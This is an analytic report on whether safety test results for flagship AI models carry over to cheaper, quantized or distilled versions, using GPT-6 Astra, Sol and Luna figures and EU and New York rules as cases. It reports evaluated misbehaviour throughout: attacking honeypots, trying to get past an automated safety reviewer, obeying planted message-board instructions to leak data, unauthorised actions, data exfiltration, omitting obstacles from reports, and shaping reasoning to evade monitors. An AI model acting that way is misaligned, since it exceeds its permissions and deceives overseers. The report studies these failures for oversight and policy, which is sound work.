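OpenAI vouched for GPT-6.1 Sol by comparing it with GPT-6 Sol, which it had released a week earlier, and did not rely on Astra's results. The comparison comes from a company statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*. GPT-6.1 Sol failed less often than GPT-6 Sol at admitting that a search tool was broken, respecting explicit restrictions and avoiding unauthorised outcomes. It never tried to bypass an automated safety reviewer. Digital Trends gives two of these results.

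| Failure rate, % | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-use safety stress test | 17.4 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Tries to get around a warning | 64.4 | 23.5 | 17.4 |

The Astra in the last column is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released at the start of September, not GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved. The article calls both models "Astra", but its 17.4% matches the rate that OpenAI gives for GPT-6 Astra in its system card. By these figures, the new Sol behaves much better than the old one and somewhat worse than GPT-6 Astra, but they don't show how it compares with GPT-6.1 Astra.

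OpenAI says little about how these models are related. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* calls the model "an upgrade to GPT‑6 Sol", which could mean more training of the same weights or a new model under an old name. The system card's section on GPT-6 Sol and the still cheaper GPT-6 Luna has one sentence on their training, which says they use "the same types of data and training" as GPT-6 Astra. That would be true of models trained separately and could also be true of a student trained partly on Astra's outputs. Because the relation is unknown, the transfer rates measured in distillation experiments can't be applied to these models.

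OpenAI has continued to test its cheaper models separately. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from 7 October, has its own alignment section. When GPT-6.1 Terra, another lower-cost model, followed on 26 October, OpenAI published the results in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The addendum lists Terra's own tests on warnings, the honeypot and deception, although its title suggests that Terra was not assessed separately. *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, covers both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

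### Gaps in the smaller models' own evidence

The September system card compares a larger model with its cheaper companions in more detail than the other documents do. OpenAI ran many of the same tests on all three GPT-6 models, but there is less evidence for the cheaper ones.

| Evidence in the system card | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, jailbreaks, planted instructions | Tested | Tested | Tested |
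| Restrictions, honeypot, deception | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Simulated internal coding traffic | Tested | Tested | None reported |
| Ability to control its reasoning and evade monitors | Tested | Tested | Omitted |
| Most demanding biology tests | Tested | Tested | Excused because of lower scores |
| Misaligned outcomes in workplace software | Tested | None reported | None reported |
| Outside alignment tests by UK AISI and Apollo | Tested | None reported | None reported |

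The section on Sol and Luna omits results from an important test, which puts a model in realistic email, messaging and sales software and counts outcomes such as unauthorised payments or leaked data. Without instructions on when to ask for approval, GPT-6 Astra produced a misaligned outcome in 3.4% of cases. A week later, the comparison published with GPT-6.1 Sol reported that GPT-6 Sol failed 17.4% of the time on a computer-use stress test, about seven times Astra's rate on that test. The workplace and stress tests may differ, but Astra's workplace result probably did not hold for GPT-6 Sol.

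### Smaller models that behaved worse, and some that behaved better

The system card also includes results for the previous generation, in which GPT-5.6 Sol was the flagship and largest model, Terra the middle tier and Luna the cheapest. In the next generation, Sol is the name of a cheaper model. All figures in the table are percentages, and lower is better.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol (largest) | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra (largest) | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
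|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the honeypot | 59.6 | 19.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tries to get around the automated reviewer | 7.3 | 4.3 | 0 | 0 | Some attempts, no rate given |
| Contacts other agents on a message board | 84 | Not given | 27 | 26 | 0 |
| Carries out an unauthorised action from the board | 52 | Not given | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Fails to refuse a severe biology jailbreak | 89.7 | Not given | 1.8 | 18.7 | 27.0 |

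GPT-6 Sol did worse than Astra in a test where the model has a browsing task but no internet connection, and can come across a message board urging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol carried out the unauthorised action in 11% of samples and Astra in none. Both tried to contact other agents about equally often, so a test that counted only contact would have missed the difference. Luna did neither, although it found the board in only 76% of samples, compared with at least 96% for the other models. OpenAI calculates the rates of contact and unauthorised action only from samples in which the model found the board.

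The gap is larger under jailbreak attacks. OpenAI used a fixed set of attacks written by other AI models, half of them by an attacker it had not used to generate training data. When these attacks were applied to severe biology requests, GPT-6 Sol failed about ten times as often as Astra, and Luna failed about fifteen times as often. On ordinary severe biology prompts, Astra and Sol both gave safe answers 99.8% of the time and Luna 98.5%, so a comparison on plain requests alone would have made the cheaper models look about as safe as Astra. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers and other safeguards that it adds in production.

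In the older generation, the cheapest model was often better behaved than the flagship. GPT-5.6 Luna attacked the honeypot a third as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the difference may be that Luna is less capable. About half of its attempts succeeded, compared with nearly nine in ten of Sol's, and a model that struggles to break in may give up before it makes a recognisable attempt. Capability is less likely to explain the difference on the automated reviewer, a second model that blocks risky commands, because most of the failures there were retries of a similar command.

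The GPT-5.6 models show no steady trend with size on the workplace test. Without the approval instructions, Sol, the largest, produced a misaligned outcome in 18.8% of cases, Terra, the middle tier, in 13.5%, and Luna, the smallest, in 19.7%. With the instructions, which are the default for users, the rates were 8.0%, 5.7% and 7.2%. Terra had the lowest rate both times, while Luna had the highest without the instructions and Sol had the highest with them. A difference of a few points between two models may also come from noise or a change in the test. OpenAI revised several of these tests in September, and GPT-5.6 Sol's honeypot rate went from 55.4% in the first version to 59.6% in the second.

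In OpenAI's simulation of its internal coding traffic, GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags for serious misbehaviour in 50,319 tasks, 36% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 66. For GPT-6 Astra, tested on a slightly different set of tasks, the fall from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 53%. Flags were very rare for all three models, so it is uncertain which of the two GPT-6 models did better. Although its total was lower, GPT-6 Sol received more flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data.

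The evidence about the smaller model's behaviour is in one respect easier to trust, even if that behaviour is worse, because the model is less aware of being tested and less able to disguise its reasoning. During the simulation, GPT-6 Sol's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 4.76% of tasks, compared with 8.83% for Astra. When asked to shape written reasoning of between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Sol followed the instructions 23.2% of the time and Astra 60.9%.

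### How far the weaker-is-safer argument goes

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging dangerous abilities, has two main thresholds, High and Critical. GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. GPT-6 Sol and Luna stayed below it, and the test results support that judgement. On a test of breaking out of sandboxes, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets, and Sol and Luna against one each. Astra exploited recently disclosed software flaws in up to 31.5% of attempts, Sol in 5.5% and Luna in none. The argument that a weaker model is safer therefore holds for this type of danger.

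OpenAI also used the argument to skip the Critical-level tests for Luna, which had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every biology test at the High level. The inference is reasonable because GPT-5.6 Sol had itself fallen short of all four Critical thresholds. Still, a cheaper model doesn't always score lower. GPT-6 Sol scored slightly higher than Astra on two of those four tests (0.534 against 0.528, and 0.463 against 0.45), though the differences are small enough to be noise and both models were well below the threshold on the second test.

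A model can be weaker than its sibling and still meet a fixed threshold, though. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, as High in both cybersecurity and biology. By November the cheaper tier had also reached Critical. According to the GPT-6.2 system card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but only Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

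The message board and the jailbreaks are clear counterexamples for propensities. A model that can do less harm per attempt may still make more attempts, and whether that makes it more dangerous overall depends on how much worse it behaves and what it can do. Anthropic's capability argument for Claude Opus 5 has the same gap, which the company addressed by publishing results from tests of Opus 5 itself.

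Price is another reason a weaker model can cause more trouble in total. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and $2 for GPT-6.1 Sol, with output prices in the same ratio. If each task takes the same number of tokens and the failure rates from the computer-use stress test apply, a customer could spend the same amount on 1,000 Astra tasks with 24 failures or 5,000 Sol tasks with 215 failures. Stress tests are designed to cause failures, so real numbers would be far lower, but the nine-to-one ratio comes mostly from the price difference.

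A lower capability rating can also mean lighter safeguards. OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of Astra with tools, but gave GPT-6 Sol and Luna the safeguards of the GPT-5.6 generation because of their ratings. Capability ratings are a sensible basis for protection against expert-level hacking, but less so for a fault like following planted instructions, where the cheaper model did worse.

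### Whether a failure carries over

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol the day after it abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, treating the two assessments as separate. That is defensible because Sol had its own results. But a developer can't consistently count a larger model's good results in favour of a smaller one while ignoring the bad ones.

A simple calculation shows how much a failure should count. Suppose that one in five models of some type has a serious alignment fault. Suppose also that in half of all pairs the two models share whatever decides the matter, such as a flaw in the training data, and in the other half their faults are independent. If the larger model passes, the chance that the smaller one has the fault drops from 20% to 10%. If the larger model fails, it rises to 60%:

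0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.6

When faults are uncommon, a failure in one model is stronger evidence about its sibling than a pass is. If the two models share nothing relevant, the chance that the sibling has the fault stays at 20% whether the first model passes or fails. The strength of the evidence depends mainly on the share of pairs with a common cause, which outsiders can't estimate without knowing how the models were trained.

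The test results suggest that models released together share some faults. Both GPT-5.6 models in the table attacked the honeypot, and none of the three GPT-6 models did. In November both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work, and both regressed in jailbreak resistance, which led OpenAI to adjust what they refuse. But GPT-6 Sol followed instructions from the message board and Astra never did, so one model passing a test doesn't reliably predict that another in its generation will pass. Three generations from one company are too few to estimate how often models released together get the same results.

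Mowshowitz considers GPT-6 Astra itself fairly misaligned, so similar results from a cheaper model are only as reassuring as Astra's own. He also expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so a new model that matches Astra's scores may be less aligned than Astra.

Whether GPT-6.1 Sol was likely to share GPT-6.1 Astra's failure depends on what caused it. If Astra overstepped its limits because it had become more persistent at long tasks, a less capable model might not have the problem. If the cause was a fault in how OpenAI graded its models during training, and Sol went through the same grading, Sol would probably have the problem too, perhaps in a milder form. Sol's improvement over GPT-6 Sol is only weak evidence against the second possibility, because a model can improve on its predecessor and still be worse than it would have been without the grading fault.

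To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to publish both models' results on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and explain as best it can why Astra failed them. It would also have to disclose whether Sol started from Astra's weights or trained on Astra's outputs or scores, and which training data and graders the two shared. Companies have commercial reasons to keep some of this secret. The test results are the least sensitive part and the most useful, because they would allow a direct comparison even if the role of Astra in Sol's training stayed unknown.

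Outsiders also need to know which build OpenAI tested. The system card's section on GPT-6 Sol and Luna often gives the reasoning effort, which sets how long a model thinks before it answers, but not the numerical precision of the weights. Customers therefore can't tell whether they are using the build OpenAI assessed or a more heavily rounded one. In an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, to reflect most use, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. A similar statement about precision would tell customers whether the experiments on quantized builds are relevant to the model they are paying for.

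## Two legal rules on derived models

Developers like OpenAI largely decide how much to test a cheaper model, but governments have begun to write rules on this. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets a developer do less for a model that resembles one it has already assessed. By contrast, a law that New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 counted some distilled models as frontier models. Three months later, she signed an amendment that removed this clause.

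To see the effect of each rule, suppose a company trains a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, at a cost of more than $100 million, and assesses it. The company then releases its own 4-bit version of the model and a smaller model that it distilled from the original in a $6 million training run.

### The European rule for a model like one already assessed

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of them. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that providers can use to show they comply. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, along with xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety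 and security. Meta and Alibaba, whose Llama and Qwen models appear in most of the experiments above, are not listed. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but has to show it in some other way.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the official English wording of that chapter. A signatory has to identify the systemic risks of its model, evaluate the model, decide whether the risks are acceptable, and send a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. Every signatory must examine four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each risk, the signatory can claim that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

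The reference model has to meet these conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code came out, or the developer has put it through the full assessment, judged its risks acceptable and sent the AI Office its Model Report.
- The developer knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, propensities, safety mitigations and affordances (the tools and resources it can use). The Code presumes this for a developer's own models.
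- Nothing else gives reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model has its own conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could come about.
- On light-weight benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities relevant to the risk, its scores are no higher than the reference model's. The developer may disregard negligible error, and small gains that don't add to the risk.
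- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safety mitigations that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

Benchmark scores, which measure what a model can do, are therefore the only evidence of similarity that the developer has to produce. The developer must know the reference model's architecture, but the new model doesn't need to share it, so a student with a completely different design can qualify as easily as a 4-bit build. Differences in propensities matter only if the developer already knows about them. The developer must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, such as measurement error, but the Code doesn't specify how large.

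If the claim of similarity holds, independent evaluators don't have to test the model for that risk before release. After release, the developer doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to the model, its reasoning or the version with the fewest safeguards. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If the claim holds for every risk, the developer doesn't have to update the report every six months, though that duty applies only to a company's most capable models. The developer must still run internal evaluations and write the Model Report, which has to justify the claim.

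The rule has a good practical case. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol a week after GPT-6 Sol. A month of outside testing for each small update would slow releases that may well be improvements, as GPT-6.1 Sol was. It would also occupy evaluators who could be testing a new flagship. The Code excuses a developer who searches for a qualified outside evaluator and can't find one, so its drafters apparently expected a shortage.

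### Whether the similarity test would have caught the failures

The models in most of these experiments are far too small to count as systemic risks. But a developer who quantized or distilled a large model in the same way would face these conditions.

The benchmark condition would have missed nearly all of the failures. Kadadekar's nine builds refused far fewer harmful requests but kept their answer quality, so their similar scores would have counted in their favour. Among the students that learned from o1-mini, Gemma gave more unsafe replies and Llama got worse at maths. Under the Code, Llama's loss in maths would help it qualify as similar, because the condition only limits gains in ability. Dang's students deleted files and accounts that nobody had asked them to delete, which no benchmark of ability measures.

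The same is true of a pair of models large enough to fall under the Code. On capability alone, GPT-6 Sol looks safer than GPT-6 Astra, since a developer could fairly disregard the two biology tests on which Sol scored very slightly higher. But Sol failed about ten times as often as Astra against severe biology jailbreaks.

A developer that had run a refusal test would have found these problems, and the condition on known differences would then have mattered. That condition covers a fall in refusals, because the Code's examples of safety mitigations include training a model to refuse certain requests. OpenAI measured Sol's failures on biology jailbreaks, so it could hardly call Sol similarly safe to Astra for biological risk unless the classifiers it adds in production compensate for those failures.

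A developer that had not run such a test would have no known difference to report. This is the rule's main weakness, because testing a derivative's behaviour can only lose the developer the exemption, while skipping the test carries no penalty. Two other parts of the Code limit the problem. Signatories still have to evaluate each model internally, although the duty covers "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and a developer could read the "and/or" as permission to concentrate on capabilities. The condition also covers differences whose importance a developer could "reasonably" foresee. Several studies have reported weaker refusals in 4-bit builds and distilled students, so the AI Office could argue that a developer who skips the test has reasonable grounds to suspect a difference. That argument is stronger for students than for 4-bit GGUF builds, which mostly kept their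 refusals.

The condition about new ways for harm to occur would not help much either. If a build refuses less often, it leads to the same harm by the same route, only more frequently, so the developer could truthfully report that it foresaw no different scenario.

The conditions on the reference model have gaps too. Any model on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as one without a full assessment under the Code, provided nothing else suggests its risks are unacceptable. A developer may also know its own model very well and still be wrong about the student. For example, van der Weijden's Qwen students kept preferences that their teacher had only because of its prompt. Under the Code, the reference model would be ordinary Qwen, and even accurate information about it would not reveal those preferences.

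A reference model can also lose its status, for example if a serious incident shows that its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or do everything it had skipped. During those months, customers can keep using a derivative that no outside evaluator has tested.

Outsiders will find it hard to see how often developers use the exemption. Developers justify its use in the Model Report, which they have to send only to the AI Office, and the duties it removes include publishing a summary.

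### Which versions the developer answers for in Europe

The 4-bit build in the example may not need a claim of similarity, because under the chapter's glossary one model can have many versions. A risk assessment has to cover the versions that together make up the model's risk, including the most advanced, those with few safeguards and those in wide use. A 4-bit build that serves most of a company's customers would clearly count as in wide use. The Model Report must also describe the versions on the market and how their risks differ.

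The developer in our example must therefore consider the build, but it need not repeat the whole assessment. If it rounded the weights after finishing the assessment, it would have to update its report before release only if the change materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risk. A shift in propensities is one of the Code's examples of such a change. The developer would have to run the tests to find out whether rounding had shifted the model's propensities, so here too the duty depends on what it already knows.

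A different rule applies when someone other than the original provider makes the derived version, as volunteers do for many of the quantized files that people download. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which complement the Code, a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is 10²⁵.

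Quantization falls far below the threshold, because none of the common methods needs a training run. A volunteer who uploads a 4-bit build therefore doesn't become its provider and has no duty to test it. Removing a model's refusal direction doesn't require training either, so by this measure someone could remove a model's refusals without becoming its provider.

The original developer remains responsible for the model it released. Its safety mitigations must suit the way it distributes the model and withstand attacks such as harmful fine-tuning. A company that publishes its weights should expect people to quantize them, and a careful assessment would include one or two common 4-bit formats. But nobody is required to test the specific file a user downloads. The compute threshold is a sensible way to decide who can handle a regulator's paperwork, since few volunteers could. It doesn't reliably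 show whether a model's behaviour has changed, because quantization alone can change how often a model refuses.

Distillation creates a new model if the student has its own fresh weights, so whoever trains it is its provider. The $6 million student probably still falls outside the EU's systemic-risk rules. New York's original law paired 10²⁶ operations with a cost of $100 million, or $1 for every 10¹⁸ operations. At that price, $6 million buys about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 60% of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A student that cost $10 million or more would reach that threshold, and its developer could then try to claim that it was similarly safe to its teacher.

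### The clause New York removed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined two kinds of frontier model in the version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025. The first was a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second was a model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model of the first kind, if the distilled model's own compute cost was above $5 million.

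The definitions narrowed the distillation clause. Knowledge distillation meant a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities", so a student much weaker than its teacher would not have counted. On-policy distillation, where the teacher only scores the student's own text, might not have counted either, since it is debatable whether that is supervised learning. The compute cost included only the final training run, at average market prices for cloud computing, and left out failed runs and the cost of generating the teacher's answers. The clause also applied only to students of a model that had itself passed the 10²⁶ and $100 million thresholds. It did not cover a student of a student, although Vo's chains of ten students show that a trait can survive many rounds of distillation.

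The duties fell on "large developers", meaning those who had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. An outsider who distilled someone else's model for $6 million would have had to distil 17 models at that price to pass the threshold. The clause would therefore have covered companies that distil their own flagship models, but not a small firm that copied one without permission.

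Our example company's student would have counted as a frontier model if its abilities were close to the teacher's. The company would have had to write and publish a safety protocol before deploying it, record its tests in enough detail for others to replicate, and withhold the student if releasing it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The protocol would also have had to describe how the company tested whether its models could be modified, or used to create another frontier model, in ways that raised the risk. This requirement would have given a developer a reason to consider quantization and distillation when it tested the flagship, too.

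The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, repealed and replaced the whole article, including this clause. When the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a frontier model will be defined as a general-purpose foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The new definition doesn't mention distillation or set a minimum cost. In January 2026, before the repeal, the National Law Review reported that distilled models would be covered.

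### Reasons for and against

The published reasons are for the rewrite as a whole, and none is specific to distillation. Hochul had signed the original bill on condition that lawmakers amend it. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), most of the changes bring the law into line with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026. The National Law Review quotes the aim of "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". A company that sells in both states benefits from having one definition, which a clause found only in New York would have prevented.

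Industry pressure also played a part. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, describes a conflict between technology companies and sponsors who wanted stronger guardrails. A technology policy coalition claimed that an early draft would harm startups while helping established companies, according to MeriTalk's *New York's AI Legislation Sparks Industry Backlash*. That complaint applies poorly to the distillation clause, since few startups would have spent $100 million on frontier models.

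There are better arguments for dropping the clause. An investigator can estimate a training run's compute from hardware records, but people can dispute whether a student has "similar or equivalent" capabilities and whether its developer used distillation at all. OpenAI's documents, for example, don't make clear how Sol relates to Astra. A company could also have avoided the clause by keeping the final run just under $5 million. Most of the damage in these experiments came from runs that cost far less, so the clause would not have covered a student like Budathoki's Gemma if someone had made one commercially.

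The case for keeping the clause rests on the same phrase about capabilities. Derivatives are usually less worrying because they can do less harm than the original, but the clause covered only students about as capable as their teachers, so that reason doesn't apply to them. The compute threshold will also increasingly miss these students if developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less training. Without the clause, a company can assess a flagship under the law and then sell a near-equivalent student with no duty to report on it. On balance the clause was worth keeping, even with its loopholes, because a company that had already spent $100 million on compute could easily afford to test one more model.

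### How California and New York treat modified versions

New York's current definition is nearly word for word the same as California's, as Cooley points out. The count of operations includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The teacher's 10²⁶ operations would therefore count toward a student that starts from a copy of the teacher's weights, perhaps with some layers removed, but not toward one that starts from new weights. The $6 million student in the example is a frontier model in the first case and reaches about 6% of the threshold in the second.

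The distinction happens to match some of the evidence. Hidden traits pass most strongly between a teacher and a student with the same starting weights, and the compute count covers such students. It does not cover cases like Tang and Yen's, where training on science answers changed how readily students that did not share the teacher's starting weights accepted harm to people.

Both states also require a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model, and again when it releases a version that it has "substantially modified". A large developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must include a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. A 4-bit build is a hard case for the phrase "substantially modified", because rounding changes almost every weight, but most of them only slightly, and the build usually answers ordinary questions as well as the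 original does.

In New York, each developer decides when a modified model needs a new report, and its published safety framework has to describe how it decides. The developer could state there that quantization never requires a new report, or it could promise to test every format it sells. Readers can check which it chose, and a large developer that breaks a promise in its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. A version made by a volunteer needs no report, because only someone who has used enough compute to train a frontier model counts as a frontier developer.

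The table compares the rules for the two derivatives, both made by the company that trained the original.

| Rule | The company's own 4-bit build | Student distilled for $6 million, with new weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Part of the assessed model; new tests depend on whether the company has reason to expect a change | Probably below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk |
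| EU guidelines on modification | Same provider as the original | The company is the provider of a new model |
| New York, as signed in December 2025 | Arguably the same frontier model, already under the company's safety protocol | A frontier model, if about as capable as its teacher |
| New York from January 2027, and California | New report only if the company counts rounding as a substantial modification | No duties, since it used about 6% of the threshold |

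None of the rules now in force would require either derivative to pass its own behavioural test. The company might still run one, as OpenAI does for its cheaper models, but in most of these cases that would be a matter of company policy.

### Naming the configuration that was tested

Ferrara's proposal would work under any of these laws. He asks evaluators to state which configuration of a model they tested, especially its numerical precision. A result would then read, for example, that Qwen3.6-27B refused 97.8% of direct harmful requests in a GGUF build averaging 5.2 bits per weight. A customer running a 2-bit AWQ build would know that the result was for a different configuration.

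The label "4-bit" is not enough, since Kaya's and Kadadekar's 4-bit GPTQ builds of the same Llama model shifted in opposite directions. The record would have to name the method, the software and any calibration text. It should also give the KV cache precision, the temperature and the chat template, each of which affected or may have affected refusals in the experiments above. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) argues that the safety assessment should cover the deployment configuration, including batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. The paper examines whether batching can make refusals less stable even when the model always picks its most probable token.

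Writing the configuration down takes almost no work, because a developer already knows what it ran. Developers' reluctance to disclose it is more likely to be commercial. Precision and batch size give some indication of how cheaply a company can serve a model, and customers who learned that their version was heavily quantized might ask for a discount. The European Code already requires signatories to run evaluations that others could reproduce, and it lists disclosing "environmental parameters" as an example of good practice. But that information would go to the AI Office and not necessarily to customers. The first version of New York's law would have required records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, which is hard to do without knowing the precision. The amended version calls for published summaries instead.

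The larger cost is retesting when a named configuration turns out not to be the one in use. Kadadekar's safety suite has 468 prompts, which a volunteer could run on the same machine that runs the model. Testing for rare misconduct costs more, because detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 scenarios per configuration. If each scenario used 100,000 input tokens, at the $10 per million that OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra, the input for one configuration would cost $23,500. The replies, the judge model and the people who check its flags would add to that.

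Testing every combination of four weight formats, two cache precisions, three reasoning settings and two batch sizes would take 48 tests and cost about $1.1 million in input tokens. A company that spent $100 million on training could afford that, though the delay and staff time might matter more than the money. It could also offer fewer configurations. A volunteer who uploads a build for free could not pay for even one full test, so the realistic standard for most of the files people download is a clear label and a few hundred prompts.
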